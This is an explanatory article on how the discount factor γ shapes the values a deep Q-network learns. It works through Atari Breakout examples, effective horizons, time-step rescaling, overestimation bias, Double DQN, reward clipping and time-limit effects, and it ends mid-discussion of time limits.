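# The discount factor and what a deep Q-network's values measure

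## What is a deep Q-network trained to estimate?

A deep Q-network is a neural network that takes in the current situation in a game or other task and estimates, as a single number for each available action, how much reward will follow. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its choices using numerical rewards, without being given the right answers. Each estimate gives less weight to later rewards, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less.

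Researchers at the AI company DeepMind built the first deep Q-networks to play Atari video games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) reports results on seven games. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) reports results for a more stable version on 49 games. Both sets include Breakout, which is simple enough to illustrate all the definitions.

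### Breakout as a decision problem

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball that knocks bricks out of a wall at the top. According to *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), the agent has the pixels, the paddle controls and the score to work with. The *state* is the situation the agent faces, here the recent screen images. An *action* is one of the available moves, such as left, right or staying put. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each action. In the Atari work, it is the change in game score, so clearing a brick gives a positive reward and most steps give zero. The agent picks an action every fourth frame, so at 60 frames a second it takes fifteen steps per second.

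An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish, such as one game. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. Always moving towards the ball is a policy, and so is pressing buttons at random.

Researchers call this kind of task a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Its one substantive assumption is that once you know the present state and action, knowing the earlier history doesn't help you predict what comes next. A single Breakout frame doesn't satisfy this assumption because it shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Bista (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the network receives the last four frames together for this reason.

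Now suppose the agent clears a brick on this step, nothing on the next, and another brick on the step after that, each for one point. The total reward is 2. The *discounted return* multiplies each reward by γ once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 it is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.81. In general, with r₀ for the reward now, r₁ for the next one and so on to the end of the episode:

discounted return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

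A *Q-value* is the discounted return expected, averaging over chance, after taking a given action in a given state and then following a given policy. It depends on the policy because moving left may be worth a lot if a competent player takes over afterwards but very little if random button presses follow. Deep Q-learning tries to estimate Q∗, the Q-value under the best policy, which is the one with the highest expected discounted return.

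### The Bellman equation

Nobody can compute Q∗ for Breakout by listing every possible future. What makes it learnable is a relation between each state and the one after it, the Bellman optimality equation:

Q∗(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q∗(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and E is the average over chance outcomes. Each later reward is delayed by one step less when counted from the next step, so the return from now equals the first reward plus γ times the return from the next step. The maximum appears because an agent that plays as well as possible from s′ onwards will collect, on average, a return equal to the largest Q∗ in s′.

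The equation also gives a procedure for computing Q∗. We start with a guess for every pair of state and action, compute the right-hand side from those guesses, replace the guesses with the results, and repeat. When γ is below 1, the guesses converge to Q∗ because each update shrinks the largest difference between any two tables of guesses. For example, if two tables differ by at most 5 anywhere and γ = 0.9, they differ by at most 4.5 after one update, because the rewards are the same for both and the two maxima, which differ by at most 5, are multiplied by γ. After a second update, the tables differ by at most 4.05. All starting points therefore converge to the one table that the update leaves unchanged. This table is Q∗, the *fixed point* of the update. In *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015) write H for the whole operation on the right-hand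 side, including γ, so that Q∗ is the unique solution of Q = HQ.

### From the equation to a network

A table with a row for every possible Breakout screen is out of the question. The deep Q-network replaces it with a function that has adjustable weights, θ. Four greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels pass through three convolutional layers, which pick up local visual patterns, and then through two fully connected layers. The last layer has one output per action, so a single pass gives Q(s, a; θ) for every move at once. Training nudges θ to shrink the squared difference between the output for the action taken and a target:

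y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

The θ⁻ marks a slightly older set of weights. The target is one real reward, r, plus the network's own discounted estimate at the next state, unless the episode ends on that step, in which case the target is just r. Training an estimate towards another estimate is called *bootstrapping*. In ordinary supervised learning, as Mnih and colleagues pointed out in 2013, the targets do not depend on the network's weights.

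Successive frames are so similar that training on them in order destabilises the network, so the agent stores its most recent million frames and trains on random samples from them (*experience replay*). The older weights θ⁻ belong to a second copy of the network, the *target network*, which keeps the target fixed between updates. The program updates this copy every 10,000 steps in the standard settings, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) also used. To choose a move, the agent takes the action with the highest output (the *greedy policy*). During training, all its moves are random at first, and one in ten is random after the first million frames, so that it keeps learning what other actions do.

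The training target uses the maximum estimated action value at the next state, so the network's output estimates the discounted return from taking an action and then playing greedily, even while the agent gathering the data plays partly at random.

### Three states by hand

A caricature of Breakout with three states, A, B and C, is small enough to solve on paper. In A the agent has a choice. It can *collect* some loose bricks for 6 points, which ends the episode, or *dig* at the side of the wall for no points, which leads to B. In B it can only dig, again for nothing, and reaches C. In C it breaks through, the ball gets behind the wall, and the episode ends with 10 points. (Digging a tunnel is a real Breakout strategy, and the 2015 network discovered it.)

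In this example, γ = 0.9 and every estimate starts at 0. Each round replaces every estimate with its target, computed from the previous round's estimates.

In round 1, the target is 10 for digging in C and 6 for collecting in A, since both end the episode. The targets for digging in A and digging in B are both 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, because the estimates for B and C were still 0 when the round began. In round 2, the estimate for B becomes 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. In round 3, the estimate for digging in A becomes 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

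| | Dig in C | Dig in B | Dig in A | Collect in A | Greedy choice in A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| Round 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | collect |
| Round 2 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 6 | collect |
| Round 3 | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 6 | dig |

A fourth round changes nothing, so these are the fixed-point values. The 10 points moved back one state per round, and the greedy policy took the worse option until they reached A.

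In practice, each Q-learning update moves an estimate only part of the way to its target. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, write the rule with a step size α, so that the new estimate is (1 − α) times the old one plus α times the target. With α = 0.1, the estimate for C would go 0, 1, 1.9, 2.71 instead of jumping straight to 10. It would still approach 10, because an estimate under this rule stops moving only when it equals its target, whatever α is. Replay and the target network likewise affect how quickly learning settles, and with a neural network whether it settles at all, but they do not appear in the equation that the final values must satisfy.

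γ does appear there. In the whole deep Q-learning algorithm it occurs in one line, the line that computes the target. Changing it moves the point where learning comes to rest:

| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dig in C | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Dig in B | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Dig in A | 2.5 | 8.1 | 10 |
| Collect in A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Greedy choice in A | collect | dig | dig |

The rules and the points are identical in all three columns. The choice in A flips where 10γ² = 6, at γ of about 0.77. An agent trained with γ = 0.5 that collects the loose bricks has not misjudged anything, since 2.5 is exactly what digging is worth at that discount. (The γ = 1 column settles because this little game always ends. In a task that never ends, an undiscounted sum can grow without limit.)

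On Atari, changing γ also changes the data, but still through the target. A different target leads to different estimates, so the agent makes different moves and sees different screens. François-Lavet and colleagues kept the rest of the 2015 algorithm and raised γ in small steps during training until it reached 0.99. Q∗ changes with each increase, so the network has to adjust its estimates to follow it.

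### Four things that are easy to confuse

People use "value" and "performance" loosely for several quantities, and in the three-state game they come apart cleanly.

- The true Q-value is fixed by the task and γ together. At γ = 0.9, digging in A has a Q∗ of 8.1 whether or not anybody trains anything.
- The output is the number the network currently gives for that action. It may be off, and how far off it tends to be in practice is an empirical matter.
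- The policy is what the agent does with the outputs. Only their order counts: an output of 7 for digging would be wrong but harmless, since 7 still beats 6.
- The score is what the designer adds up at the end, here the plain total of points.

| | True Q-value of digging in A | Output | Greedy choice | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| γ = 0.9, after two rounds | 8.1 | 0 | collect | 6 |
| γ = 0.9, after three rounds | 8.1 | 8.1 | dig | 10 |
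| γ = 0.5, after three rounds | 2.5 | 2.5 | collect | 6 |

The first and last rows have the same low score for different reasons. More training fixes the first, where the network's output is wrong. Further training at γ = 0.5 won't gain the missing 4 points in the last row, because the output there is already perfect.

The real Breakout figures need the same care. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99 throughout and published the network's value estimates over a stretch of play. The estimate was about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks, rose to about 21 just before the ball broke through the wall, and passed 23 once the ball was behind it. Van Hasselt and colleagues list the same network's average Breakout score as 401.2, compared with 31.8 for a professional human tester and 1.7 for random play.

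An estimate of 23 next to a score of 401 looks like a gross underestimate, but the two numbers measure different things. The training procedure departed from the game in more ways than the discount:

| | In the training target | In the reported score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discount | 0.99 per step | none |
| Size of rewards | every positive reward counts as 1 | actual game points |
| End of an episode | loss of a life | end of the game, or five minutes |
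| Random moves | none after the first action | one in twenty |

With rewards capped at 1, even an agent that cleared a brick on every step forever would have a discounted return of only 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so no correct output could come near 401. The same number, counted in steps, is called the effective horizon, the usual summary of how far ahead a discounted value reaches. To check the outputs fairly, one has to compare them with the discounted return that the agent goes on to collect, as van Hasselt and colleagues did, and treat the game score as a separate measurement.

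van Seijen and colleagues give the two standards names. The learning metric is the discounted sum that the agent optimises. The performance metric is the one by which the designer judges the resulting policy, typically an undiscounted sum over a limited time, and their example is the five-minute Atari score. It is convenient to label the discounts in the same way: the *training discount* is the γ in the target, and the *evaluation discount* is the γ by which someone judges the policy, equal to 1 when total reward is what counts. For the original Atari network the training discount was 0.99 and the evaluation discount was 1.

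## How does the discount factor set the horizon of a Q-value?

With a training discount of 0.99, a point on the next step counts for 0.99 of a point now. A point ten steps away counts for 0.904, and a point a hundred steps away for 0.366. The weights keep shrinking but never reach zero, so rewards at every future step count toward a Q-value. The effective horizon, which is the sum of the weights, is still a useful summary.

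### The effective horizon and the half-life

Call the sum of all the weights S:

S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

The sum S = 1 + γ + γ² + … is the discounted value of one point on every step forever. Multiplying every term by γ gives the same sum without its first term, so γS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1 − γ). This is the effective horizon, which *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) traces to Kearns and Singh. At γ = 0.99, one point on every step forever has the same discounted value as one undiscounted point on each of 100 steps and nothing afterward.

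The weights on future rewards extend well beyond one effective horizon, which is 1/(1 − γ) steps. The weights from step n onwards are the full sequence of weights multiplied by γⁿ, so the first n steps hold a share 1 − γⁿ of the total. When n is one effective horizon and γ is close to 1, γⁿ is close to 1/e, so about 63% of the weight falls within the effective horizon and 37% falls beyond it.

The half-life is the delay at which a reward loses half its weight. Solving γʰ = 1/2 gives

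h = ln 2 / (−ln γ)

which is about 0.69 of the effective horizon when γ is near 1. The seconds in the table assume the standard Atari rate of 15 decisions a second.

| γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | Weight within one effective horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 steps (0.7 s) | 6.6 steps (0.4 s) | 65% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps (6.7 s) | 69 steps (4.6 s) | 63% |
| 0.997 | 333 steps (22 s) | 231 steps (15 s) | 63% |
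| 0.999 | 1,000 steps (67 s) | 693 steps (46 s) | 63% |

Nearly equal discount factors can have very different horizons. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the weight on the next step by less than 1% but multiplies the horizon by ten. For this reason, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, used discount factors of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on up to 0.998, which roughly doubles the horizon each time, from 2 steps to 512.

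A five-minute Atari game contains 4,500 decisions, so the original network's 100-step horizon covers about 2% of the game. On the first move, a brick that the agent will clear one minute later has a weight of about 0.0001 at γ = 0.99, compared with 0.41 at γ = 0.999. A point scored on the last step has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ at γ = 0.99. But the agent makes a new estimate at every step and measures delays from that step, so the brick's weight rises to nearly 1 by the time the ball is about to hit it.

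The length of the horizon depends on how much of the tail one ignores. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon as the number of steps that hold all but a share ε of the total weight, which is log ε / log γ, rounded up. At γ = 0.99 that is 299 steps for ε = 5% and 459 steps for ε = 1%. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) instead matches the fading weights to a flat window of h steps with the same average delay, using γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1). At γ = 0.99 the average delay is 99 steps and the window is 199 steps. The horizon for this one discount could therefore fairly be given as anything from 69 to 459 steps.

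### One point soon or two points later

Suppose an agent must choose between a path that gives 1 point after 10 steps and one that gives 2 points after 80. In an Atari game, these delays are about 0.7 and 5.3 seconds. Neither path gives any other reward, so the Q-values are γ¹⁰ and 2γ⁸⁰.

| γ | 1 point after 10 steps | 2 points after 80 steps | Greedy choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.0004 | 1 point |
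| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.895 | 1 point |
| 0.997 | 0.970 | 1.573 | 2 points |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 points |

The two paths are equally good when γ¹⁰ = 2γ⁸⁰. Dividing both sides by 2γ¹⁰ gives γ⁷⁰ = 1/2, so the preferred path changes at γ = 2^(−1/70), or about 0.9901, where the half-life is exactly 70 steps. The second path's reward is twice as large but arrives 70 steps later, so that path is better only if a reward's weight falls by less than half over those 70 steps. At γ = 0.99 the half-life is about 69 steps, and the first path is slightly better.

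Both rewards lie inside the 100-step effective horizon. If every reward inside the horizon counted in full, the agent would take the 2 points. Rewards beyond the horizon can still affect the agent's choice. A reward 300 steps away, or three effective horizons, has a weight of only 0.049, but if it is worth 20 points, its discounted value is 0.98, which is higher than that of the single point after 10 steps.

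The delays affect the choice only through their 70-step difference. If we postpone both rewards by another 1,000 steps, both values shrink by the same factor and the preference doesn't change. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which concerns reward models for robots, derives exponential discounting from this property. If D(t) is the weight at delay t, and an extra delay s always multiplies the weight by the same factor regardless of t, then D(t + s) = D(t)D(s). The only continuous weights that satisfy this without growing over time have the form e^(−λt), with constant λ ≥ 0. An agent with a fixed γ therefore doesn't switch its preference between two rewards merely because both have come closer. The preference reverses in the table because the agents there have different discounts.

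### A preference can flip twice

In some problems, raising γ switches the preferred action only once, from a sooner reward to a later one. This happens in the three-state game, the two-reward choice, and one of two small examples from Samiei and colleagues. In that example, the left branch gives a reward of 10 at once and the right branch leads to a large, distant reward. The listed values of the right branch fit 200γ⁴, which exceeds 10 when γ is above about 0.47.

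In their other example, the left branch again gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives 0 on the first step, 50 on the second and −50 on the third, so its value is 50γ − 50γ².

| γ | Left | Right | Greedy choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.5 | left |
| 0.3 | 10 | 10.5 | right |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | right |
| 0.7 | 10 | 10.5 | right |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | left |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | left |

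Left and right have equal value when 50γ − 50γ² = 10, which happens at γ of about 0.276 and 0.724. Below 0.276, the gain of 50 is discounted too heavily to outweigh 10 now. Between the two thresholds, the gain keeps a fair amount of weight while the loss one step later has noticeably less, so right has the higher value. Above 0.724, the loss nearly cancels the gain. The total reward is 10 on the left and 0 on the right, so in this example the agent chooses the better total when its horizon is very short or very long, but not when it is in between.

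Descartes' rule of signs limits how often the preference between two fixed streams of reward can flip as γ goes from 0 to 1. Subtracting one stream from the other step by step gives a sequence of differences, and the preference can flip at most as many times as that sequence changes sign. In the two-reward choice, the differences are −1 and then +2, so the preference can flip at most once. In this fork, they are +10, −50 and +50, so it can flip at most twice. A game in which gains and losses alternate many times could in principle have many flips, so an agent's preferences at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 do not determine what it prefers in between.

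### Discounting as a chance that the game ends

The same Q-values arise without discounting if, after each step, the episode ends with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent does.

To collect a reward t steps away, the agent has to survive t draws of the lottery, which happens with probability γᵗ. The draws have nothing to do with the play, so if the expected reward at that step would have been E[rₜ] without the lottery, it is γᵗE[rₜ] with it. Adding up over all steps gives

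E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + γ²E[r₂] + …

and this is the discounted Q-value. The argument works for any policy, any starting state and any first action. The two problems therefore give every policy the same value, and they have the same best policies.

The Bellman equation gives the same answer. Under the lottery, the game either continues with probability γ and is then worth max Q(s′, a′), or ends with probability 1 − γ and is then worth 0. The expected value at the next state is therefore γ max Q(s′, a′), and adding the reward r gives the Q-learning target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

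Fedus and colleagues prove that discounting rewards by γ gives the same expected return as leaving them undiscounted in an episode that continues with probability γ at each step, a result they credit to Lattimore and Hutter. They write γ = e^(−λ), where λ is the *hazard rate*, the rate at which an episode may end before the agent collects a future reward. For γ = 0.99, λ is about 0.01005 per step.

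In the lottery version, the measures of horizon describe how long games last. The average game has 1/(1 − γ) steps, half of all games end by the half-life, and about 63% end within one effective horizon. Real Breakout has no random ending, but its ideal Q-values at γ = 0.99 are exactly right for a version in which every decision carries a 1% risk of ending the game and the average game lasts under seven seconds.

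Discounting and a random chance of ending at each step are equivalent only on average. With γ = 0.99, a guaranteed point after 100 steps always has a discounted return of 0.366, whereas with a 1% chance of ending at each step and no discount, the agent gets the full point 36.6% of the time and nothing otherwise. The discount also applies in addition to any real risk in the task. If the game itself has a 1% chance of ending at each step and the designer trains with γ = 0.99, a reward t steps away has a weight of 0.9801ᵗ, and the effective horizon is about 50 steps instead of 100.

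A constant, known risk that the task will end gives a principled reason for choosing a particular γ. If the risk is constant but unknown, the right weights are no longer exponential. Without a constant, known risk, the designer needs another basis for choosing γ. Marcus Hutter complains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that geometric discounting, though appropriate for an agent with survival probability γ per cycle, introduces a new and arbitrary time scale of 1/(1 − γ).

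### Why values grow as γ nears 1

Raising γ also makes the values themselves larger, which matters for a network that has to estimate them. The effect is clearest in a *continuing task*, one that never ends. If a policy earns r̄ per step in the long run, its discounted return is roughly r̄ times the sum of the weights, r̄/(1 − γ), wherever it starts. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, give the exact decomposition, using a result by Blackwell from 1962:

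value of a state = r̄/(1 − γ) + (how much better or worse than average the state is) + (an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1)

This decomposition holds for policies whose long-run average reward doesn't depend on the starting state, and Q-values decompose the same way. The first term is the same for every state and action, so it doesn't affect which action is chosen.

The example is a loop of three states, A to B to C and back to A. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 3 points and the other moves give none, so the average reward is 1 point per step. The same formula gives the figures for a discount factor of 0.999.

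| γ | Common term | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 5 | 6.1 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.1 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 101.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,001.0 | 999.0 | 1,000.0 |

The gap between the best and worst states stays close to 2 throughout, while the values rise from about 5 to about 1,000. A 1% error hardly matters in the first row, but in the last row it is about 10, five times the difference between A and B.

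If the network had the same error everywhere, the error would not affect its choices. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that raising all the values by the same amount preserves the order of the actions. But a network has to learn the common term separately for different states and actions, and it makes different errors for each. Those errors have to stay below the *action gap*, the difference between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions in a state.

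Naik and colleagues propose estimating the average reward and subtracting it from every reward before learning. This removes the term common to all the values and leaves the differences between them. It also cancels any constant added to the rewards. Adding 5 points to every step of a continuing task doesn't change which policy is best, but without the subtraction it adds 500 to every value at γ = 0.99. In their experiments, the subtraction let Q-learning use discount factors very close to 1 without losing performance.

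Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested the remedy on larger problems. They turned six Atari games, including Breakout, into continuing tasks, in which losing the last life restarts the game and rewards continue. Deep Q-networks and the other standard algorithms they tested did poorly when γ was large or when a constant was added to every reward. Subtracting the average reward made the agents insensitive to the added constant and greatly improved their performance when γ was large. Performance still fell as γ rose, but less steeply. The common term therefore seems to cause much, but not all, of the trouble with long horizons.

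In games that end, the total reward is finite, which caps the values even at γ = 1. But the values of successive states can still be very close. If no reward arrives on a step, the value of the current state is γ times the value of the next one, so the two differ by only 1% at γ = 0.99 and 0.1% at γ = 0.999. In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) wanted the longer horizon for games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where several hundred steps can separate one reward from the next. A reward 300 steps away has a weight of 0.05 at γ = 0.99 and 0.74 at γ = 0.999. But when successive states have such similar values, an update to one tends to change the estimate for the next, which moves the network's training target. Pohlen and colleagues added a penalty for updates that change the estimate at the next state, and with it they could train stably at γ = 0.999. Their agent beat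 the average human on 40 of 42 games, but it also learned from human demonstrations and used other new techniques, so the longer horizon doesn't explain the whole result.

Learning can stall when the discount factor is very close to 1, even with a method designed to converge at any discount. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) reports that above γ = 0.9999, the difference in value between successive unrewarded states, (1 − γ)Q, gets close to the noise from the learning updates. The method therefore used γ between 0.99 and 0.9998 on hard Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) uses a variant of the deep Q-network to tune an evolutionary search program as it runs. With one choice of reward, discounts of 0.9998 and 1 were the most reliable settings for three of four problem sizes, but larger discounts also made learning less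 stable.

### Steps and seconds

γ is a rate per step, and a step can be any length. If the original Atari agent chose an action on every frame instead of every fourth, a discount of 0.99 would still give it a horizon of 100 steps, but those steps would last 1.7 seconds instead of 6.7. To keep the old horizon, the designer has to spread the discount over four steps and use the fourth root of 0.99, about 0.9975.

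In *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) give a general rule that the discount per step should be γ^δt, where γ is the discount for one unit of physical time and each step lasts δt units. Each reward should also be scaled in proportion to δt, so that an agent that acts more often doesn't collect more reward merely by taking more steps. If the discount per step is fixed instead, the physical horizon shrinks towards zero as the steps get shorter. *Robo-Dopamine* uses the same discount rule, written as e^(−λh) for a step of length h, to cope with different control frequencies.

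A controller for a rocket engine shows how misleading a bare γ can be. In a rotating detonation engine, detonation waves travel round a ring-shaped chamber, and Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine*, trained controllers to adjust the fuel injection pressure in a simulated one. (Their learning method trains a policy directly and doesn't act greedily on Q-values, but γ has the same role in the return.) They fixed a physical horizon T first and then set

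γ = 1 − Δt/T

where Δt is the time between decisions, so that the effective horizon is always T/Δt steps. For the controllers that adjust separate segments of the chamber, T was 10 units of simulation time and Δt ranged from 0.25 to 8. That range of step lengths calls for discounts from 0.975 down to 0.2. They found that training went better this way than with one fixed γ. A separate controller, which sets the same pressure everywhere, had T = 100 and Δt = 10, giving γ = 0.9.

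The table converts their units to real time at about 49 microseconds per unit, the rate they give for a laboratory engine. The table also includes OpenAI Five, the system that beat professional players at the video game Dota 2. According to *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), OpenAI Five used γ = 1 − 1/6300, and 16 of its steps took 2.1 seconds.

| System | Length of a step | γ | Horizon in steps | Horizon in time |
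| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Atari network | 67 ms | 0.99 | 100 | 6.7 s |
| OpenAI Five | 131 ms | 0.99984 | 6,300 | 14 min |
| Engine, segments, shortest step | 0.012 ms | 0.975 | 40 | 0.49 ms |
| Engine, segments, longest step | 0.39 ms | 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.49 ms |
| Engine, uniform pressure | 0.49 ms | 0.9 | 10 | 4.9 ms |

The engine controllers with discount factors of 0.975 and 0.2 have the same horizon, and the one with 0.9 has a horizon ten times as long.

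The engine rule fixes the sum of the weights, measured in physical time, while the power rule fixes how fast the weights decay. The two rules nearly agree when a step is short compared with the horizon, but at the longest step, with Δt = 8 and T = 10, the power rule would give a discount factor of e^(−0.8), or about 0.45, instead of the engine rule's 0.2.

Designers can also tie γ to the length of the episode. *XQCfD* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), which trains simulated robot arms and hands, uses a rule from Hansen and colleagues that sets the effective horizon to one fifth of the episode, but never below 20 steps or above 200. An episode of 500 steps gets a horizon of 100 steps and γ = 0.99. Between these limits, a reward on the last step has a weight of somewhat under 1% at the start, however long the episode is. Halving the length of each step also leaves the horizon the same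 in seconds, because the episode then has twice as many steps and the horizon doubles with it. For a five-minute Atari game, one fifth would be 900 steps, so the horizon would be capped at 200 steps, or 13 seconds, and γ would be 0.995.

Adjusting γ doesn't undo every effect of shorter steps. An action that lasts a sixtieth of a second can change the future less than one that lasts a fifteenth, so the action gap shrinks with the step. Tallec and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, the Q-value of each action differs from the value of the state by at most an amount proportional to δt. In the limit of continuous time, all actions in a state have the same Q-value, so Q-values can't be used to tell which action is best. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) identifies this shrinking signal as the central difficulty for value-based learning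 at high decision rates. In Tallec and colleagues' experiments, deep Q-learning failed at small time steps even with γ rescaled correctly. Their alternative learns the value of the state separately from the advantage of each action, and divides the advantage by δt so that it stays a reasonable size however short the step.

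## Does a trained network's output match the discounted return?

If a deep Q-network had learned Q∗ exactly, its outputs would equal, on average, the discounted returns it then collected by playing greedily. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared the two for the original Atari network and found that the outputs were too high in all 49 games.

### Predictions compared with returns

"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" compares two averages for a network trained with the 2015 settings. The first is the network's highest output in each state, averaged over the states it visited in 125,000 steps of play and measured at regular intervals during training. The second is the discounted return that the best policy actually obtained from each state, averaged over several episodes after training. Without bias, the two averages would agree at the end of training.

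"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" plots the network's outputs against the discounted returns for six games, with six training runs each. The outputs consistently ended up well above the returns. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the excess was large enough to require a logarithmic scale, and the scores dropped as the outputs rose sharply. In Pong, the outputs were only slightly too high, and the agent still played optimally.

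A mismatch proves that the outputs are not Q∗, but outputs can also match the discounted return of a very poor policy without being Q∗. For example, an agent that never scores has a discounted return of 0, and a network that outputs 0 everywhere predicts this perfectly. Montezuma's Revenge comes close to this case, since the original network scored 0 there and the human tester scored 4,367.

### Why taking the maximum inflates the estimates

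Much of the excess comes from the maximum in the training target. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 9 or 11. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two averages 10.5, because it is 11 in three of the four equally likely cases.

With more actions, at least one estimate is more likely to be far too high. If m actions are equally good and their errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε, the highest estimate is too high by ε(m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. That is 0.6ε for 4 actions and 0.89ε for 18, the largest number of actions in the Atari games. Van Hasselt and colleagues also proved that the bias doesn't depend on independent errors or on any particular source of error. If the estimates for m equally good actions average to the true value but have a mean squared error of C, the highest is too high by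 at least √(C/(m − 1)).

Bootstrapping then compounds the bias by an amount that depends on γ. If taking the maximum adds an error b at every state, the total bias B in each estimate satisfies B = γ(B + b), so B = γb/(1 − γ). With b = 0.5, the bias is 4.5 at γ = 0.9, 49.5 at γ = 0.99 and 499.5 at γ = 0.999. Real networks correct some of their errors during training, so these figures only illustrate how strongly the bias can depend on γ.

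The remedy is to choose the action with one set of estimates and take its value from another. In the example with two actions worth 10, an independent second set of estimates gives an average of 10, whichever action has the higher estimate in the first set. Double DQN, van Hasselt and colleagues' version of this remedy, uses the two networks that DQN already has. The current network chooses the next action, and the older target network supplies its value.

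This brought the outputs much closer to the returns. The median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and the human tester 100%. The Asterix score rose from 6,012 to 15,150, although the Breakout score fell from 401 to 375. They changed only the target and kept the settings that Mnih and colleagues had tuned for the original network, so this is good evidence that overestimation had been harming play in some games.

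Double DQN still overestimates values, because its target network is a delayed copy of the current one and shares many of its errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) tested Double DQN on 57 games and found overestimation in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. They then trained two sets of outputs on one shared network, with each set supplying values for the other's targets. Overestimation fell in 42 of the 57 games and performance improved in 47. When they used two entirely separate networks, overestimation fell further and often turned into underestimation, but the overall score was lower than with shared layers.

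*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a different source of inflation. A network tends to give similar outputs for the same action on similar screens, so when an action earns a reward, the update also raises that action's output at the next state. The maximum is then likely to select the same action again, which raises the target and so the output. If the network trained repeatedly on this one transition, its output would approach r/(1 − γ), the return from earning the reward r on every step forever, even though the agent may have earned it only once.

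Chen and colleagues found that in the game Alien, the network unusually often gave its highest output at the next state to the action the agent had just taken. On its own this is weak evidence, because successive frames are so similar that the same move is often best in both.

### Clipped rewards and artificial endings

A mismatch can come from estimation error, but it can also occur when a network perfectly learns a discounted sum other than the one the designer intended.

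The Atari networks train on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so that the same training settings can work for games with very different scores. Suppose one path leads to a single target worth 100 points and another, equally long, leads to two targets worth 10 points each. After clipping, the two small targets together count for about twice as much as the large one, so the network values the second path more highly, even at γ = 1. No other discount factor would reliably correct this, because discounting depends on when a reward arrives, not on its size. Clipping is still common. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) describes an agent that reduces every Atari reward to −1, 0 or +1 according to its sign.

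The end of an episode also affects the network's output, because the target there is just the last reward. This is correct if the game is really over. But designers often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps to start again somewhere else, when more rewards would have followed. Treating the time limit as a true ending trains the network to output values that leave out those rewards.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated the effect in a small grid with goals worth 50 and 20 points in opposite corners. Each move subtracts 1 point, the discount factor is 0.99, and every episode stops after three steps. The agent starts in a random cell, and its observations don't include the time left.

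In a cell next to the larger goal, the value of moving to it is 50 − 1 = 49. Further out, one move in three is the last of its episode. The target for that move is −1, and for the others it is −1 plus 0.99 times the value of the next cell. On average this gives

value = −1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × (value of the next cell) = −1 + 0.66 × (value of the next cell)

The time limit acts like a one-in-three chance that the game ends on each move, which lowers the effective discount from 0.99 to 0.66.

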